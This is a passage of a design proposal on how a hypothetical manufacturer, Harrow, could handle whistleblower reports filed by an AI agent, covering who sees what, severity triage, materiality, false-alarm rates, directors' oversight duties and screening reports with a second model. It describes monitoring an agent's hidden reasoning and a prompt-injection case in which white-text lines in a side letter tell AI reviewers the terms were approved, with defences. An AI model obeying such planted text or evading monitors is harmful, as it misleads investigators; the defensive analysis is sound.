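Anonymity has one benefit worth keeping when the reporter is an AI system, mostly for human whistleblowers. If the committee never tells an accused officer whether a report came from a person or from software, he can't be sure there is a person to look for. An employee who called the hotline about the side letters would then be a little safer, because the report could have come from the agent.

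### Hiding the notes while monitoring the AI

The agent writes notes before it files a complaint. If Ellen opens the session the next morning and reads "possible overstatement, records mention CFO", she will know the agent is the reporter. A private place to write could prevent this, but it would also make the agent harder to supervise, and the people who monitor AI systems want to read such notes.

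*AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests hiding the agent's reasoning about a report, like its notes, from a suspected user. Monitors would still see the reasoning, because leaving it unmonitored would remove one of the main warning signs of a misaligned AI.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) partly conflicts with protecting the reporter's identity. It calls for developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected, so that authorised parties can reconstruct what happened. That suits Harrow's committee, but the paper also calls for interfaces that let end users inspect what the agent did on their behalf. A complete view would show Ellen the report.

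The phrase "on their behalf" can be read to exclude the report, because the agent reconciled the receivables for Ellen but filed the report for the company, under a rule that the audit committee wrote. Ellen's view can therefore show the matched payments and the open items and leave out the report. It should list the work by invoice, because a list by minute would show her a 22-minute gap. Every session, including those with nothing to report, should carry a notice that the company keeps some records of the agent's work that users can't open. The notice is true, and because it appears in every session, Ellen can't infer from it whether the agent filed a report in hers.

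Giving monitors access helps only if they don't work for the accused, as system administrators sometimes do. Harrow could have an automated monitor read everything and send the security team only alerts about the agent's conduct, such as an attempt to guess a password, without the allegation. The security team could stop the session at any time. If the team wanted to know more, the committee's lawyers and an outside AI specialist would open the notes together. The drawback is that an analyst who can't see the context will sometimes misjudge an alert.

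The log must also show any changes made to it by the agent or an administrator. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it runs and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to omit such a log.

### Who at Harrow may see what

The table below is a design proposal for the side-letter report. "Lawyers" means the audit committee's own lawyers.

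| Field | On receipt | During the investigation | When the finance chief responds | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation and facts | Chair, lawyers, provider | Investigators as well | He sees the questions and the facts behind them | Committee, lawyers, provider's archive |
| Names of witnesses | Lawyers, provider's routing software | Investigators as well | Job roles only, where possible | Lawyers |
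| Cited documents | Lawyers | Investigators as well | Fresh copies from Harrow's archive | Lawyers |
| Model version and instructions | Chair, lawyers, provider's system | Investigators, outside AI specialist | Not shown | Committee. The team that maintains the agent sees any fault, without the case details |
| Session number, exact time and log | Lawyers. The provider's system holds the time | Outside AI specialist, with Ellen as "user A" | Not shown | Lawyers, sealed |
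| Agent's notes | Lawyers, automated monitor | Outside AI specialist | Not shown | Lawyers, sealed |
| Ellen's name | Lawyers, sealed | Investigators, if the chair approves an interview | Not shown | Lawyers, sealed |

Ellen is most exposed when the committee questions the finance chief. He will then know what somebody found, and if she is the only analyst who reconciles those accounts, he can guess that she reported it. The committee can make guessing harder by asking for every side letter from the quarter, not only the nine, and by including sales it has no doubts about. It should also tell him in writing that retaliation against anyone he suspects of being the source will count against him, even if he suspects the wrong person.

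## Sorting reports by severity and deciding what reaches the board

Harrow's committee has settled who may see each part of the report on the side letters. Someone still has to judge how serious the report is, who should handle it and how soon the directors must hear of it. Companies call this initial assessment triage. ISO's international guideline *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021) uses triage to categorise a report, take preliminary measures, set its priority and assign it for further handling. ISO suggests considering how likely the suspected wrongdoing is and how badly it would affect staff, the organisation and outsiders.

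### The steps in order

The steps below are a design proposal that spells out ISO's definition, with the side letters as the example.

1. Acknowledge the report. The provider's software returns its fixed receipt to the agent. A human reporter would also get a date to check back.
2. Screen for conflicts. The software removes the chief financial officer, and everyone who works for him, from the list of recipients.
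3. Classify the subject. The agent chose "revenue", and a reviewer confirms or corrects that.
4. Grade the severity on the scale below.
5. Assign the report to a named person, here one of the committee's lawyers.
6. Set a deadline for the first check and enter it in the case file.
7. Notify the people whom the severity level entitles to know, here the committee's chair.

The conflict screen has to come before classification, because otherwise someone with a conflict could read the report while classifying it. When a report names a senior officer, the software can grade it and notify the chair within a minute, since the name alone determines the severity level.

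Under Safecall's *Whistleblowing Policy*, a template for the hotline provider's clients, Safecall notifies a reserve recipient if the allegations concern one of the client's chosen recipients, and the chairman of the board if they concern all of them. Notifying the chairman would have failed at Enron, where Kenneth Lay was both chairman and chief executive. Harrow should name an independent director instead.

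Some measures can't wait for the later steps. Wachtell Lipton's *Managing Corporate Whistleblower Complaints from Preparation to Resolution* (2024), a law firm's checklist for the first days after a complaint, lists preserving documents before learning the facts. Harrow's lawyers already have the nine side letters that the agent copied, but not the emails about those letters. They could have automatic deletion suspended across the whole company, which would reveal less to the finance chief than suspending it only in his department.

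### A four-level severity scale

PwC's *Overseeing internal investigations* (2025), guidance for audit committees, recommends that companies have a written escalation protocol, make it as specific as possible and review it every year. It also recommends telling the committee chair "right away" about anything that could affect financial reporting, the integrity of management or the external audit, or that could reach the media. Its five questions for deciding whether an allegation needs the committee's oversight cover possible misstatements, fines or changed disclosures, serious weaknesses in internal controls, the involvement of key people, and action needed to prevent public harm.

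The scale below draws on PwC's questions and ISO's factors. The levels and deadlines are proposals for Harrow.

| Level | What puts a report here | Who handles it | Deadline | When the committee hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, critical | Any of the five triggers listed below | The committee's lawyers | Preserve documents within 24 hours and check the cited records within two working days | The chair hears the same day |
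| 3, serious | Bribery, a hidden product danger, misuse of data or a failed control that could bring a fine or change the company's disclosures | Head of compliance | First check within five working days | The chair hears within a week |
| 2, moderate | A breach of law or policy with limited harm, such as one employee's false expense claims | A compliance investigator | A finding within 30 days | Quarterly summary |
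| 1, low | Questions, complaints about manners, and mismatches that belong on the exceptions list | The department concerned | A reply within 30 days | A count in the quarterly summary |

A report goes straight to the chair if it does any of the following:

- connects a senior officer with the matter
- alleges accounting fraud, meaning deliberate falsification of the company's own accounts
- points to a possible material misstatement, even an innocent one
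- alleges retaliation against someone who raised a concern
- suggests that somebody is destroying or altering evidence.

Fraud and misstatement fall within the committee's own duties, and the company may be about to publish the affected figures. Retaliation and the destruction of evidence continue to do damage while a report is awaiting review. A report of immediate danger to life needs to go first to someone who can stop the machine or recall the product, and the chair needs to be told the same day.

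Harrow should decide who hears of a report based on its severity, and use likelihood to decide how much work follows. The chair would learn of the side letters the same day, but a full investigation would wait until the lawyers had opened the nine invoices. Many risk scales multiply likelihood by severity, which would work badly for a concern raised by an AI because nobody yet knows how often the agent is right. A low guess would push a serious allegation about the finance chief down to level 2.

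### Why a percentage does not settle materiality

To apply the misstatement trigger, a reviewer needs some idea of what is material. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which is influential staff guidance but not a binding rule, treats a matter as material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would consider it important. Under the Supreme Court's test for investors, a fact is material if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to them.

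Companies and auditors had, as a rule of thumb, treated misstatements of less than 5% as immaterial unless the circumstances were egregious, such as theft by senior management. SEC staff accepted 5% as a first step but said that relying on any percentage alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small misstatement may be material if it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, turns a loss into a profit, keeps the company within the terms of its loans, raises managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction.

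Suppose the goods in Harrow's disputed sales cost 75% of their selling price. Reversing all $38 million of sales would then remove $9.5 million of profit, about 8% of the quarter's $120 million. If accountants decided that Harrow should reverse only half of the sales, profit would fall by $4.75 million, or about 4%, and a reviewer using the shortcut might close the case. But if Harrow had beaten the analysts' profit forecast by $3 million, it would have missed the forecast without that $4.75 million.

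The revenue overstatement can still be material despite its smaller effect on profit. In the staff's view, if a company materially overstates an important figure such as revenue, the accounts as a whole mislead investors, even when an equal overstatement of expenses leaves earnings unchanged.

Intent also affects how serious a misstatement is. The SEC staff warned companies not to assume that small deliberate misstatements are immaterial, since managers who adjust earnings presumably expect investors to care about the result. Deliberate false entries may also break the law on accurate books and records, even when they are immaterial. An outside auditor who discovers an illegal act must make sure the audit committee is adequately informed of it, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

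For these reasons, the first day is too early to judge materiality. The bulletin quotes the view of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, that such judgments "can properly be made only by those who have all the facts". The reviewer of Harrow's report has nine invoices and doesn't know whether a returns reserve exists, so the reviewer should ask only whether the misstatement could be material if the report were true. The reviewer can raise a report's level if the percentage is large, but should never lower it because the percentage is small.

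### Immediate notice, quarterly summaries and full access

Only immediate notice would help with the side letters. If the agent files its report in January, Harrow publishes its results in February and the committee reads a quarterly summary in April, investors will have relied on the disputed revenue for two months. But immediate notices take up the chair's attention, and a chair who receives too many urgent messages will start to skim them.

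Quarterly summaries are better for spotting patterns, such as five minor complaints about the same warehouse. PwC suggests that management give the chair details of complaints at least quarterly, including their nature, a preliminary assessment of risk, and the business units and places affected. At a company with many complaints, it suggests a quarterly summary with an occasional closer look at the details. In both versions, management chooses what to describe and how. Harrow's committee can check the summary against the monthly case list that comes directly from the hotline provider.

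Full access lets a director open any case at any time, so management can't choose which cases directors see. But part-time directors won't read hundreds of files, so full access is most useful for drawing samples. Suppose the committee's lawyers reopen 25 randomly chosen closed cases each quarter. If reviewers had wrongly dismissed one case in ten, the sample would have about a 93% chance of including at least one wrongly dismissed case. A sample that size would often miss a rare fraud, so sampling can check how carefully people close cases but can't replace the triggers.

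California's SB 53, which the governor approved in September 2025, requires a mixture of these arrangements at any "large frontier developer", broadly a company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains AI models using very large amounts of computing power. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires such a company to provide an internal process through which certain employees can anonymously report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The company must update the reporter every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but if a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share doesn't apply to that person.

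The exception for accused officers offers limited protection. It removes the company's duty to show the accused officer the report but doesn't expressly forbid the company from sharing it. It also doesn't mention the officer's subordinates, and the remaining recipients include other executives as well as directors. Harrow's conflict screen is stricter on each of these points.

SB 53 wouldn't apply to Harrow, which is a manufacturer, and software can't use the law's internal reporting channel. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that even at the companies the law covers, the channel is for "a select group of employees". The law defines them as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model.

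SB 53's monthly and quarterly intervals are still useful. A person who gets no monthly update may complain, but an agent isn't waiting for one, so nobody would notice if its report stalled. Harrow's monthly case list should therefore show the number of days since anyone last worked on each case. A quarter is too long for critical matters. Elsewhere in SB 53, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

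### How many reports people make

Reporting in 2025 was the highest in NAVEX's data, with a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees, up from 1.57 in 2024. The median substantiation rate fell from 46% to 44%, and the median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28. Accounting cases took 40 days, and bribery cases took 68.

Companies of Harrow's size receive about 1.2 reports per 100 employees, so with 20,000 employees it could expect about 240 a year, compared with 330 at the overall median rate. Accounting matters were 2.3% of all the reports in the data and 4.3% at the median organisation, which would mean between five and ten a year at Harrow. The same calculation for retaliation gives between three and eight. These are few enough to send every one to the chair, even though organisations substantiate only about one retaliation complaint in six.

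Harrow shouldn't treat the medians as targets. The middle 80% of organisations ranged from 0.3 to 13.6 reports per 100 employees. The share of accounting reports that organisations substantiated fell from 61% to 46% in one year, which is too large a change to support firm conclusions. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), also found large differences between companies in substantiation rates and investigation times. Companies with more mature whistleblowing practices generally received more reports, so a low number of reports may indicate a problem.

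Closing times can mislead as well. In 2025, organisations closed between 15% and 25% of cases within 24 hours, depending on the subject. NAVEX warns that many of these are still under investigation in another department and only look closed in the software. When Harrow refers a case, it should change the name of the person responsible and leave the case open.

### The false-alarm problem

These figures are invented, because nobody has published error rates for a reporting agent in a real company. Suppose Harrow's AI agents run 2,000,000 sessions a year, and 40 of those sessions come across real wrongdoing. The agents detect it 80% of the time, so they file 32 true reports and miss 8. They also file a report in 0.1% of innocent sessions.

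Even a false alarm rate of one in a thousand produces about 2,000 false reports, because there are 1,999,960 innocent sessions. The agents also file 32 correct reports, so precision, the share of filed reports that concern real wrongdoing, is 32 divided by 2,032, or about 1.6%.

| | Reports from people | Reports from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 240 | 2,032 |
| True reports | About 100 | 32 |
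| Share that are true | 44% | 1.6% |
| Cases open at once | 18, if each takes 28 days | 223, if each takes 40 days |

The agents would send more than eight times as many reports as the workforce but find only about a third as many real problems. However, most of the problems the workforce found would be minor, and the 32 found by the agents might include the side letters.

Precision is so low because wrongdoing is so rare. Only one session in 50,000 involves wrongdoing, so even a small false alarm rate produces far more false reports than true ones. To match the 44% precision of reports from people, the agents could file only about 41 false reports a year. That is a false alarm rate of 0.002%, or about one in 49,000 sessions without wrongdoing, which is roughly as rare as wrongdoing itself.

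A report from the agent with a 1.6% chance of being true is still informative. It raises the estimated chance that the session involves wrongdoing from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 64, a nearly 800-fold increase. That is easily enough to justify spending half an hour checking the invoices.

Harrow could require stronger evidence before an agent files a report, but it would then miss more problems. The second and third rows below show how detection might fall as the threshold rises, using figures that are also assumed for illustration.

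| Threshold | Detection | False alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Precision | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80% | 0.1% | 32 | 2,000 | 1.6% | 8 |
| Higher | 60% | 0.01% | 24 | 200 | 11% | 16 |
| Very high | 40% | 0.002% | 16 | 40 | 29% | 24 |

The right row depends on how much harm a missed case would do. For expense claims and other moderate matters, Harrow can choose a high threshold, because employees already report them and a missed one does limited harm. For critical matters, it should keep the threshold lower and spend money on checking, because an agent may be the only one that has compared the ledger with the contracts.

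That is feasible only if the first check is quick. At 30 minutes each, 2,032 reports would take about 1,000 hours, or half of one person's working year. At two hours each, they would need two full-time reviewers. A second automated screen might do some of that work.

The easiest improvement is probably to look for shared causes. The calculation treats false reports as unrelated, but agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 false reports concern customers' rights of return, and the agents filed them because they can't read the account that holds the reserve for those returns. Read-only access to that account would prevent all 600 without raising the reporting threshold for anything else. Reviewers should therefore record the innocent explanation for each false report in a form that lets them count how often each one recurs.

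The chair needs separate protection from false reports. If 5% of them connected a senior officer with the matter, the chair would receive about 100 a year, or two a week. That is tolerable if the first message is short and makes clear that nobody has checked the report yet. The chair can wait up to two working days for the lawyers' check before deciding anything, unless evidence or a person is at risk. If the number rose to two a day, the committee should fix the agents' instructions before considering relaxing the trigger.

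### What directors must do with a warning

A log of more than 2,000 reports also affects what directors can later claim not to have known. Suppose Harrow is incorporated in Delaware, as many large US companies are. Delaware's courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them information about the company's central risks, and to respond when it produces warnings, known as red flags. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. *Audit Committee Guide* (Lipton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) stresses how hard it is to hold directors liable under it. A plaintiff must show bad faith, such as a "sustained or systemic failure" of oversight, and a business decision that turned out badly isn't enough.

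A 2019 case concerned the board's duty to have an oversight system at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. Blue Bell had food safety programmes, but no board committee oversaw food safety and no protocol required managers to tell the directors about problems. Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed. In September 2025, a lower Delaware court also refused to dismiss claims that directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company, had failed to set up systems to oversee compliance with drug regulations (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*).

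The duty to respond matters more once a report exists. In November 2019, a former deputy general counsel of Regions, a large bank, wrote to the board of its holding company that the bank's overdraft practices broke federal rules. The directors hired outside lawyers to investigate, but the practices continued, and the bank later paid $191 million in penalties and remediation. In *Brewer v. Turner*, decided in September 2025, the Delaware Court of Chancery largely refused to dismiss a shareholder's claim against the directors. The shareholder wants them to repay the $191 million personally, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*. Sidley's *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level "Red Flag"* (2025) concludes that, at the motion-to-dismiss stage, a court can still infer bad faith if directors hire lawyers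 to investigate but don't correct the problem in time. Such a ruling allows a lawsuit to continue and doesn't establish that any director did wrong.

The warning at Regions came from a person, so we can only infer how a court would treat a warning from software. According to the National Law Review, a red-flag claim typically requires that directors knew of the warning. If the log shows that Harrow's chair opened the agent's report on January 14, the chair can't plausibly claim ignorance when the company publishes the disputed revenue in February. The defence would have to rest on what the committee did between those dates.

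If no director opened the report, the log would help the directors show that they were unaware of the warning, but it would also expose them to a claim that they breached the other duty. A plaintiff would ask why the system recorded a warning about the finance chief but never delivered it to the board. The directors would find this especially awkward to answer if they had approved a rule that sent such reports to the finance department.

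Directors could also argue that a source with a precision of 1.6% doesn't produce red flags. The argument has some merit. In a 2022 case about a gas explosion, a Delaware court held that knowing of general risks from safety breaches elsewhere in the company wasn't a sufficient red flag. But the argument would be stronger for a vague report than for one that links nine invoices to nine side letters, which a lawyer could check in an afternoon. It would also be much weaker if the committee had never measured the agents' precision.

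None of these cases requires a company to use AI to look for wrongdoing, and every logged report creates a record that a shareholder may later obtain. A cautious board might therefore decide not to let agents report, but the directors would then depend on management for news of management's own conduct, and a regulator could still find the evidence of fraud in the ledger.

Lipton and colleagues warn that if a committee doesn't carry out a review its own procedures require, that failure may count as evidence of a lack of due care. Harrow should therefore promise a two-day check only for critical reports, and only if it has enough lawyers to keep the promise after a surge in reports.

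It also needs good records of the reports it dismisses, since a court will mostly see those in hindsight. In *Hughes v. Hu*, a 2020 case against the audit committee of a company with a long history of poor controls, the company produced no documents to rebut the claim that the committee met rarely and briefly. The court thought it more reasonable to infer that no such documents existed than that the company had withheld evidence that would have helped it. For each dismissed report, Harrow's reviewer should record which records they opened, what innocent explanation they found and who confirmed it, with the date.

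## Using machine learning to sort and summarise reports

Checking 2,032 agent reports a year would take Harrow's reviewers about 1,000 hours, and software could do some of that work. Many compliance departments already use AI for related tasks. In a 2026 NAVEX survey, 49% of respondents said they used it for risk assessment and scoring, and 27% to support investigations. But Case IQ's *2026 Investigative and Case Management Benchmark Report* (2026) found that manual workflows and limited automation still slow cases down after a report arrives.

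### What the products do

NAVEX's *Where AI fits in whistleblowing and incident management* describes an online form that adapts its questions to the reporter's answers. Other tools translate messages, suggest a subject label, summarise files and attachments, and list cases that may be related or duplicates. Another searches for implicated employees' names across different spellings, name orders and alphabets. That would help Harrow's conflict screen when an officer's name appears only in the narrative, though it might not connect "book now per CFO" with the person who is CFO.

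SpeakUp, a competitor, launched an investigation tool in November 2026. According to *SpeakUp launches AI tool for internal investigations* (Mitchell, 2026), the company says its software compares each report with the client's policies, links related allegations, drafts replies to the reporter and assigns each task to someone. It also flags contradictions in the evidence, suggests interview questions and updates a draft of the final report as the case develops. It cites the source of each finding, which may be its most useful feature because investigators can check the finding against the source.

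These descriptions come from the vendors, and neither company gives an accuracy figure. SpeakUp gives only business figures, saying that more than 750 organisations use its existing software and that it spoke to more than 100 investigators while designing the new tool. NAVEX says investigators must review every AI suggestion, which is sensible, but a buyer still can't tell from this how many suggestions will be wrong.

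Research on rewriting gives some idea of the risk that a summary will distort a report. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) instructed language models to rewrite consumer complaints while preserving every fact. Two other models then compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One found that 3.3% of the rewrites contained a change that could affect the outcome, and the other found 11.7%. A summary must also leave things out, so its error rate could well be higher.

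### From a report's text to a label

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. It first converts a report into numbers. An older method counts words and phrases and gives more weight to those that few other reports contain, so "side letter" would count for more than "invoice". Newer classifiers use a language model to produce numbers that reflect meaning as well as vocabulary.

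To train the classifier, the vendor supplies past reports that people have labelled. The training program adjusts the classifier's weights until its labels match most of the human ones. For a new report, the classifier combines the numbers and weights into a score for each label. Suppose the side-letter report scores 2 for "revenue", 1 for "expenses" and 0 for "personnel". A standard formula raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This gives 67%, 24% and 9%, so the label is "revenue" with a confidence of 67%.

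That figure is a real probability only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 67 of every 100 labels with that confidence are correct. Harrow would have to check this on its own reports.

A language model can triage reports without being trained on past cases. It receives instructions, the severity scale and the report, and writes a label with an explanation. It can also write "90% confident", but it generates that number as text, so the number may not match how often the model is right. A company can get a better estimate by reading the probability the model assigns to each permitted label, where the vendor exposes it, or by running the same report several times and comparing the labels.

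A language model's explanation helps a reviewer see what the model relied on, but a classifier is far cheaper. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities and no text, on about 5,000 grading decisions. Jev cost six cents for all of them, and the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. Jev's accuracy differed significantly from theirs in only 8 of 27 comparisons, and Jev was more accurate in four of those. At Harrow's volume either option costs very little, so the choice should depend on the errors each one makes.

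### What researchers have measured

The closest published test concerns hospitals. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 5,074 synthetic incident reports, asking whether Minnesota's rules required the hospital to report each event. The models could ask for missing facts before answering. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right in 95.3% of cases.

In 257 cases, the rules were unclear and the correct answer was to send the case to a person. The highest score on these was 66.5%. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the complete, unambiguous reports but on only 7.8% of the unclear ones, most of which it classified as reportable. Even GPT-5.5 produced no questions in 16% of the cases with missing facts. Harrow's side letters are such a case, because the grade depends partly on whether a returns reserve exists. A "critical" label for that report is more useful if the model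 also requests the reserve account.

Priest's main experiment tested whether writing style affects decisions. The models rewrote complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. They made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Changing relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changing the style. Still, a borderline report from an employee who writes badly could get a different grade from a polished version of the same report.

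Identifying a problem is also easier than identifying who caused it. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a synthetic test of insider threat detection, all ten models recognised a telephone fraud attack, but only two identified the account holder as the victim rather than the culprit. Eight of the models wrongly escalated one of 48 innocent employees, while another, Llama 3.3 70B, escalated 39. A triage model at Harrow could similarly blame the clerk who typed the entry notes.

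Banks have the same problem with false alarms. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), fixed rules escalated 78% of the suspicious money-laundering alerts, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were suspicious. Language models alone were not competitive. A system that also retrieved evidence and checked the model's reasoning performed best.

Regulators have published less. The SEC logged a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in a year, up nearly 19%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC enforcement haul hits $17.9B*. The law firm Gibson Dunn reports that SEC staff have used topic modelling, which groups documents by the words they share, to find connections among tips. In Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026), three consultants suggest that generative AI could sort tips by how specific and verifiable they are, but their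 proposal is not evidence that the SEC does this.

### Does AI make cases slower?

The median time to close a case rose from 21 to 28 days in 2025. NAVEX's *Case Closure Time increased by 33% year-over-year* suggests AI as one possible reason, because people have to check its output, which adds a step. NAVEX says it "can only speculate" and considers a shortage of staff and money the most likely cause.

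The mechanism is plausible, but the data give it little support. Reading an AI summary takes minutes, so it could add a week only if the case waited in somebody's queue. An extra step should also lengthen slow cases, but Ervine (2026) reports in *Whistleblowing* that the share of cases open for more than 100 days fell. NAVEX says the time for accounting and financial reporting fraud cases fell from 51 days to 49. That change is too small to be strong evidence, especially since NAVEX's benchmark report gives 40 days for accounting cases.

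Comparing similar cases with and without AI would settle this, but NAVEX has not published such a comparison. Harrow could record when each AI output appears and when a person approves it. If summaries sit unread for four days, the remedy is to change who reviews them.

### Screening the agents' reports with a second model

In the invented Harrow example, agents filed 32 true reports and about 2,000 false ones a year. Suppose a second model screens them and passes 90% of the true reports and 2% of the false ones. About 29 true and 40 false reports remain, so precision rises from 1.6% to about 42%.

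The 2% figure is doubtful because a vendor would probably measure it on ordinary innocent records, while each of the 2,000 false reports describes a situation that one model has already misjudged. If the second model tends to make the same mistakes, it might pass 20% of these reports, leaving 400 false reports and a precision of about 7%, even though it would still score 2% on the vendor's test.

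| Second screen | True reports passed | False reports passed | True left | False left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | All | 32 | 2,000 | 1.6% |
| Accurate, with independent errors | 90% | 2% | 29 | 40 | 42% |
| Less accurate, with independent errors | 80% | 5% | 26 | 100 | 20% |
| Accurate on ordinary records, but shares the agents' errors | 90% | 20% | 29 | 400 | 7% |
| Same, but never rejects a true report | 100% | 20% | 32 | 400 | 7% |

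Independence therefore matters more than either model's accuracy. The less accurate model makes errors independently of the agents, and its precision is almost three times that of the more accurate model, which repeats the agents' errors. The more accurate model catches every true report, but this barely helps because it also passes 400 false ones.

Language models often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two AI answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so when one was wrong, another was wrong about 60% of the time instead of 8%. If the same multiple applied to Harrow's 2%, about 15% of the false reports would get through and precision would be about 9%. Judging AI answers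 is a different task from judging accusations, but the result makes the 20% in the example look realistic.

Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A panel of ten judges, made up of five smaller models each run with two kinds of prompt, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth about 1.4.

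Buying the second model from another company may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation across providers (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). Using a different type of model may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when Jev made its most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

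Pairing a leading model with a small one that anyone can download reduced the correlation to 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, which is too close to guessing for their independence to be useful. By majority vote, a mixed panel of 11 did slightly worse than the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%).

Giving Harrow's second screen different evidence is a more promising way to make it independent. In the last section's example, 600 of the false reports arose because the agents couldn't read the account that holds the returns reserve. Any model that judges those reports from the same records will probably be misled too, whoever built it. A simple program that looks up the reserve account could reject them all. The second screen should therefore open the records itself, including some the agent couldn't see, and record its own assessment before it receives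 the agent's conclusion. Recording its assessment first also limits two biases that Rao and Callison-Burch note from earlier research, language models' preference for longer answers and for their own work.

### How sorting software fails

The most serious failure is a report that gets a low score and never reaches a person. An FBI system estimates the probability that a tip is a useful lead, and according to the Department of Justice, this score only sets the order of human review, with the highest-scoring tips first. For social media posts, however, a score also serves as a filter, and only posts above a threshold reach the system. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* quotes a 2019 email in which an FBI technology specialist discussed two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and expected more such cases. FBI officials say a person assesses every tip, but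 the bureau redacted much of the information about the system, so outsiders can't tell how often it is wrong.

Software developers sort bug reports by severity in a similar way. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), three trained models missed 31% to 64% of the reports that people had marked critical, mostly by rating them one level too low. For one model, having a person read every report in the top levels caught 95% of the critical ones, but this required reading 57% of all reports, or about 74% with a more realistic mix of reports. That much reading can use up most of the time the software was supposed to save.

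A second danger is text written to influence the model. If someone at Harrow adds a line in white type to a side letter to tell AI reviewers that the auditor has approved the terms, the agent may copy it into the evidence and the second model may treat it as true. People can also learn which words raise or lower a classifier's score, even though a classifier doesn't follow instructions. The screening model should have no tools, and its output should be limited to the permitted labels. It should also flag any text addressed to an AI. In tests by Guey and colleagues, a one-sentence instruction made models report almost all such messages in plain English.

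Overlong reports can do similar harm even when the writer doesn't intend to deceive. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* describes error-filled submissions of more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision. Reviewers who receive such documents will be tempted to read only the summary.

AI tools can also expose a reporter's identity, because somebody has to send them the text or the recording. The SEC's inspector general found that an SEC lawyer had secretly recorded a whistleblower interview and used an unapproved AI service to transcribe it (SEC OIG's *Investigative Summary*, 2026). Harrow should give investigators an approved transcription and translation tool inside the provider's system, since investigators without one may use whatever is on their phones. The software should replace names with labels before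 any model reads a report. It should also search for related cases only among those the user is already allowed to open. Otherwise a compliance officer working on an expenses case could learn that a sealed case about the finance chief exists.

The last danger is that an implicated officer's department tunes the model. Finance could raise the threshold for revenue reports and describe the change as a way to reduce false alarms. Even without such a change, if finance staff had closed past revenue complaints as unfounded, a classifier trained on those decisions would rate such complaints as unimportant. Priest notes a similar problem in the complaint data, where the recorded outcomes are what the companies said they did, not findings about what the customer deserved. Harrow's committee should approve every change to the model, its instructions and its thresholds, and exclude from the training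 data any case closed by someone with a conflict of interest.

### What a person must always read

The rule below is a design proposal. "Read" means reading the original report. A summary or translation may accompany the original but not replace it. Someone fluent in the original language should check the translation of any serious report.

1. A person reads every report that a human being sent.
2. A person reads every agent report that would be serious or critical on Harrow's severity scale if it were true, whatever score it received.
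3. A person reads any report on which the agent and the second screen disagree about severity, or for which a model says that important facts are missing.
4. A person reads any report that contains hidden text, text addressed to an AI, or a file the software could not open.
5. A person reads a random sample of everything else.
6. Software may raise a report's severity level or move it up the queue. Only a person may lower the level, merge reports as duplicates or close a case.

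The first clause adds little work, because Harrow expects only about 240 human reports a year. It also follows the law firm Debevoise's advice, which Ervine summarises in another post, that companies should take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because one valid concern in an otherwise baseless complaint can cause trouble if nobody investigates it properly. A classifier is likely to give such a complaint a low score.

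Under the second clause, a person would read nearly everything the agents file, because the agents are instructed to report only serious matters. The second screen would save Harrow little reading. If it discarded reports, it would save roughly half of one person's working year but reject about 3 of the 32 true reports, and the side letters might be among the three. A random sample would be a poor safeguard, because checking 200 of the 1,963 rejected reports would have only about a 28% chance of finding any of those three.

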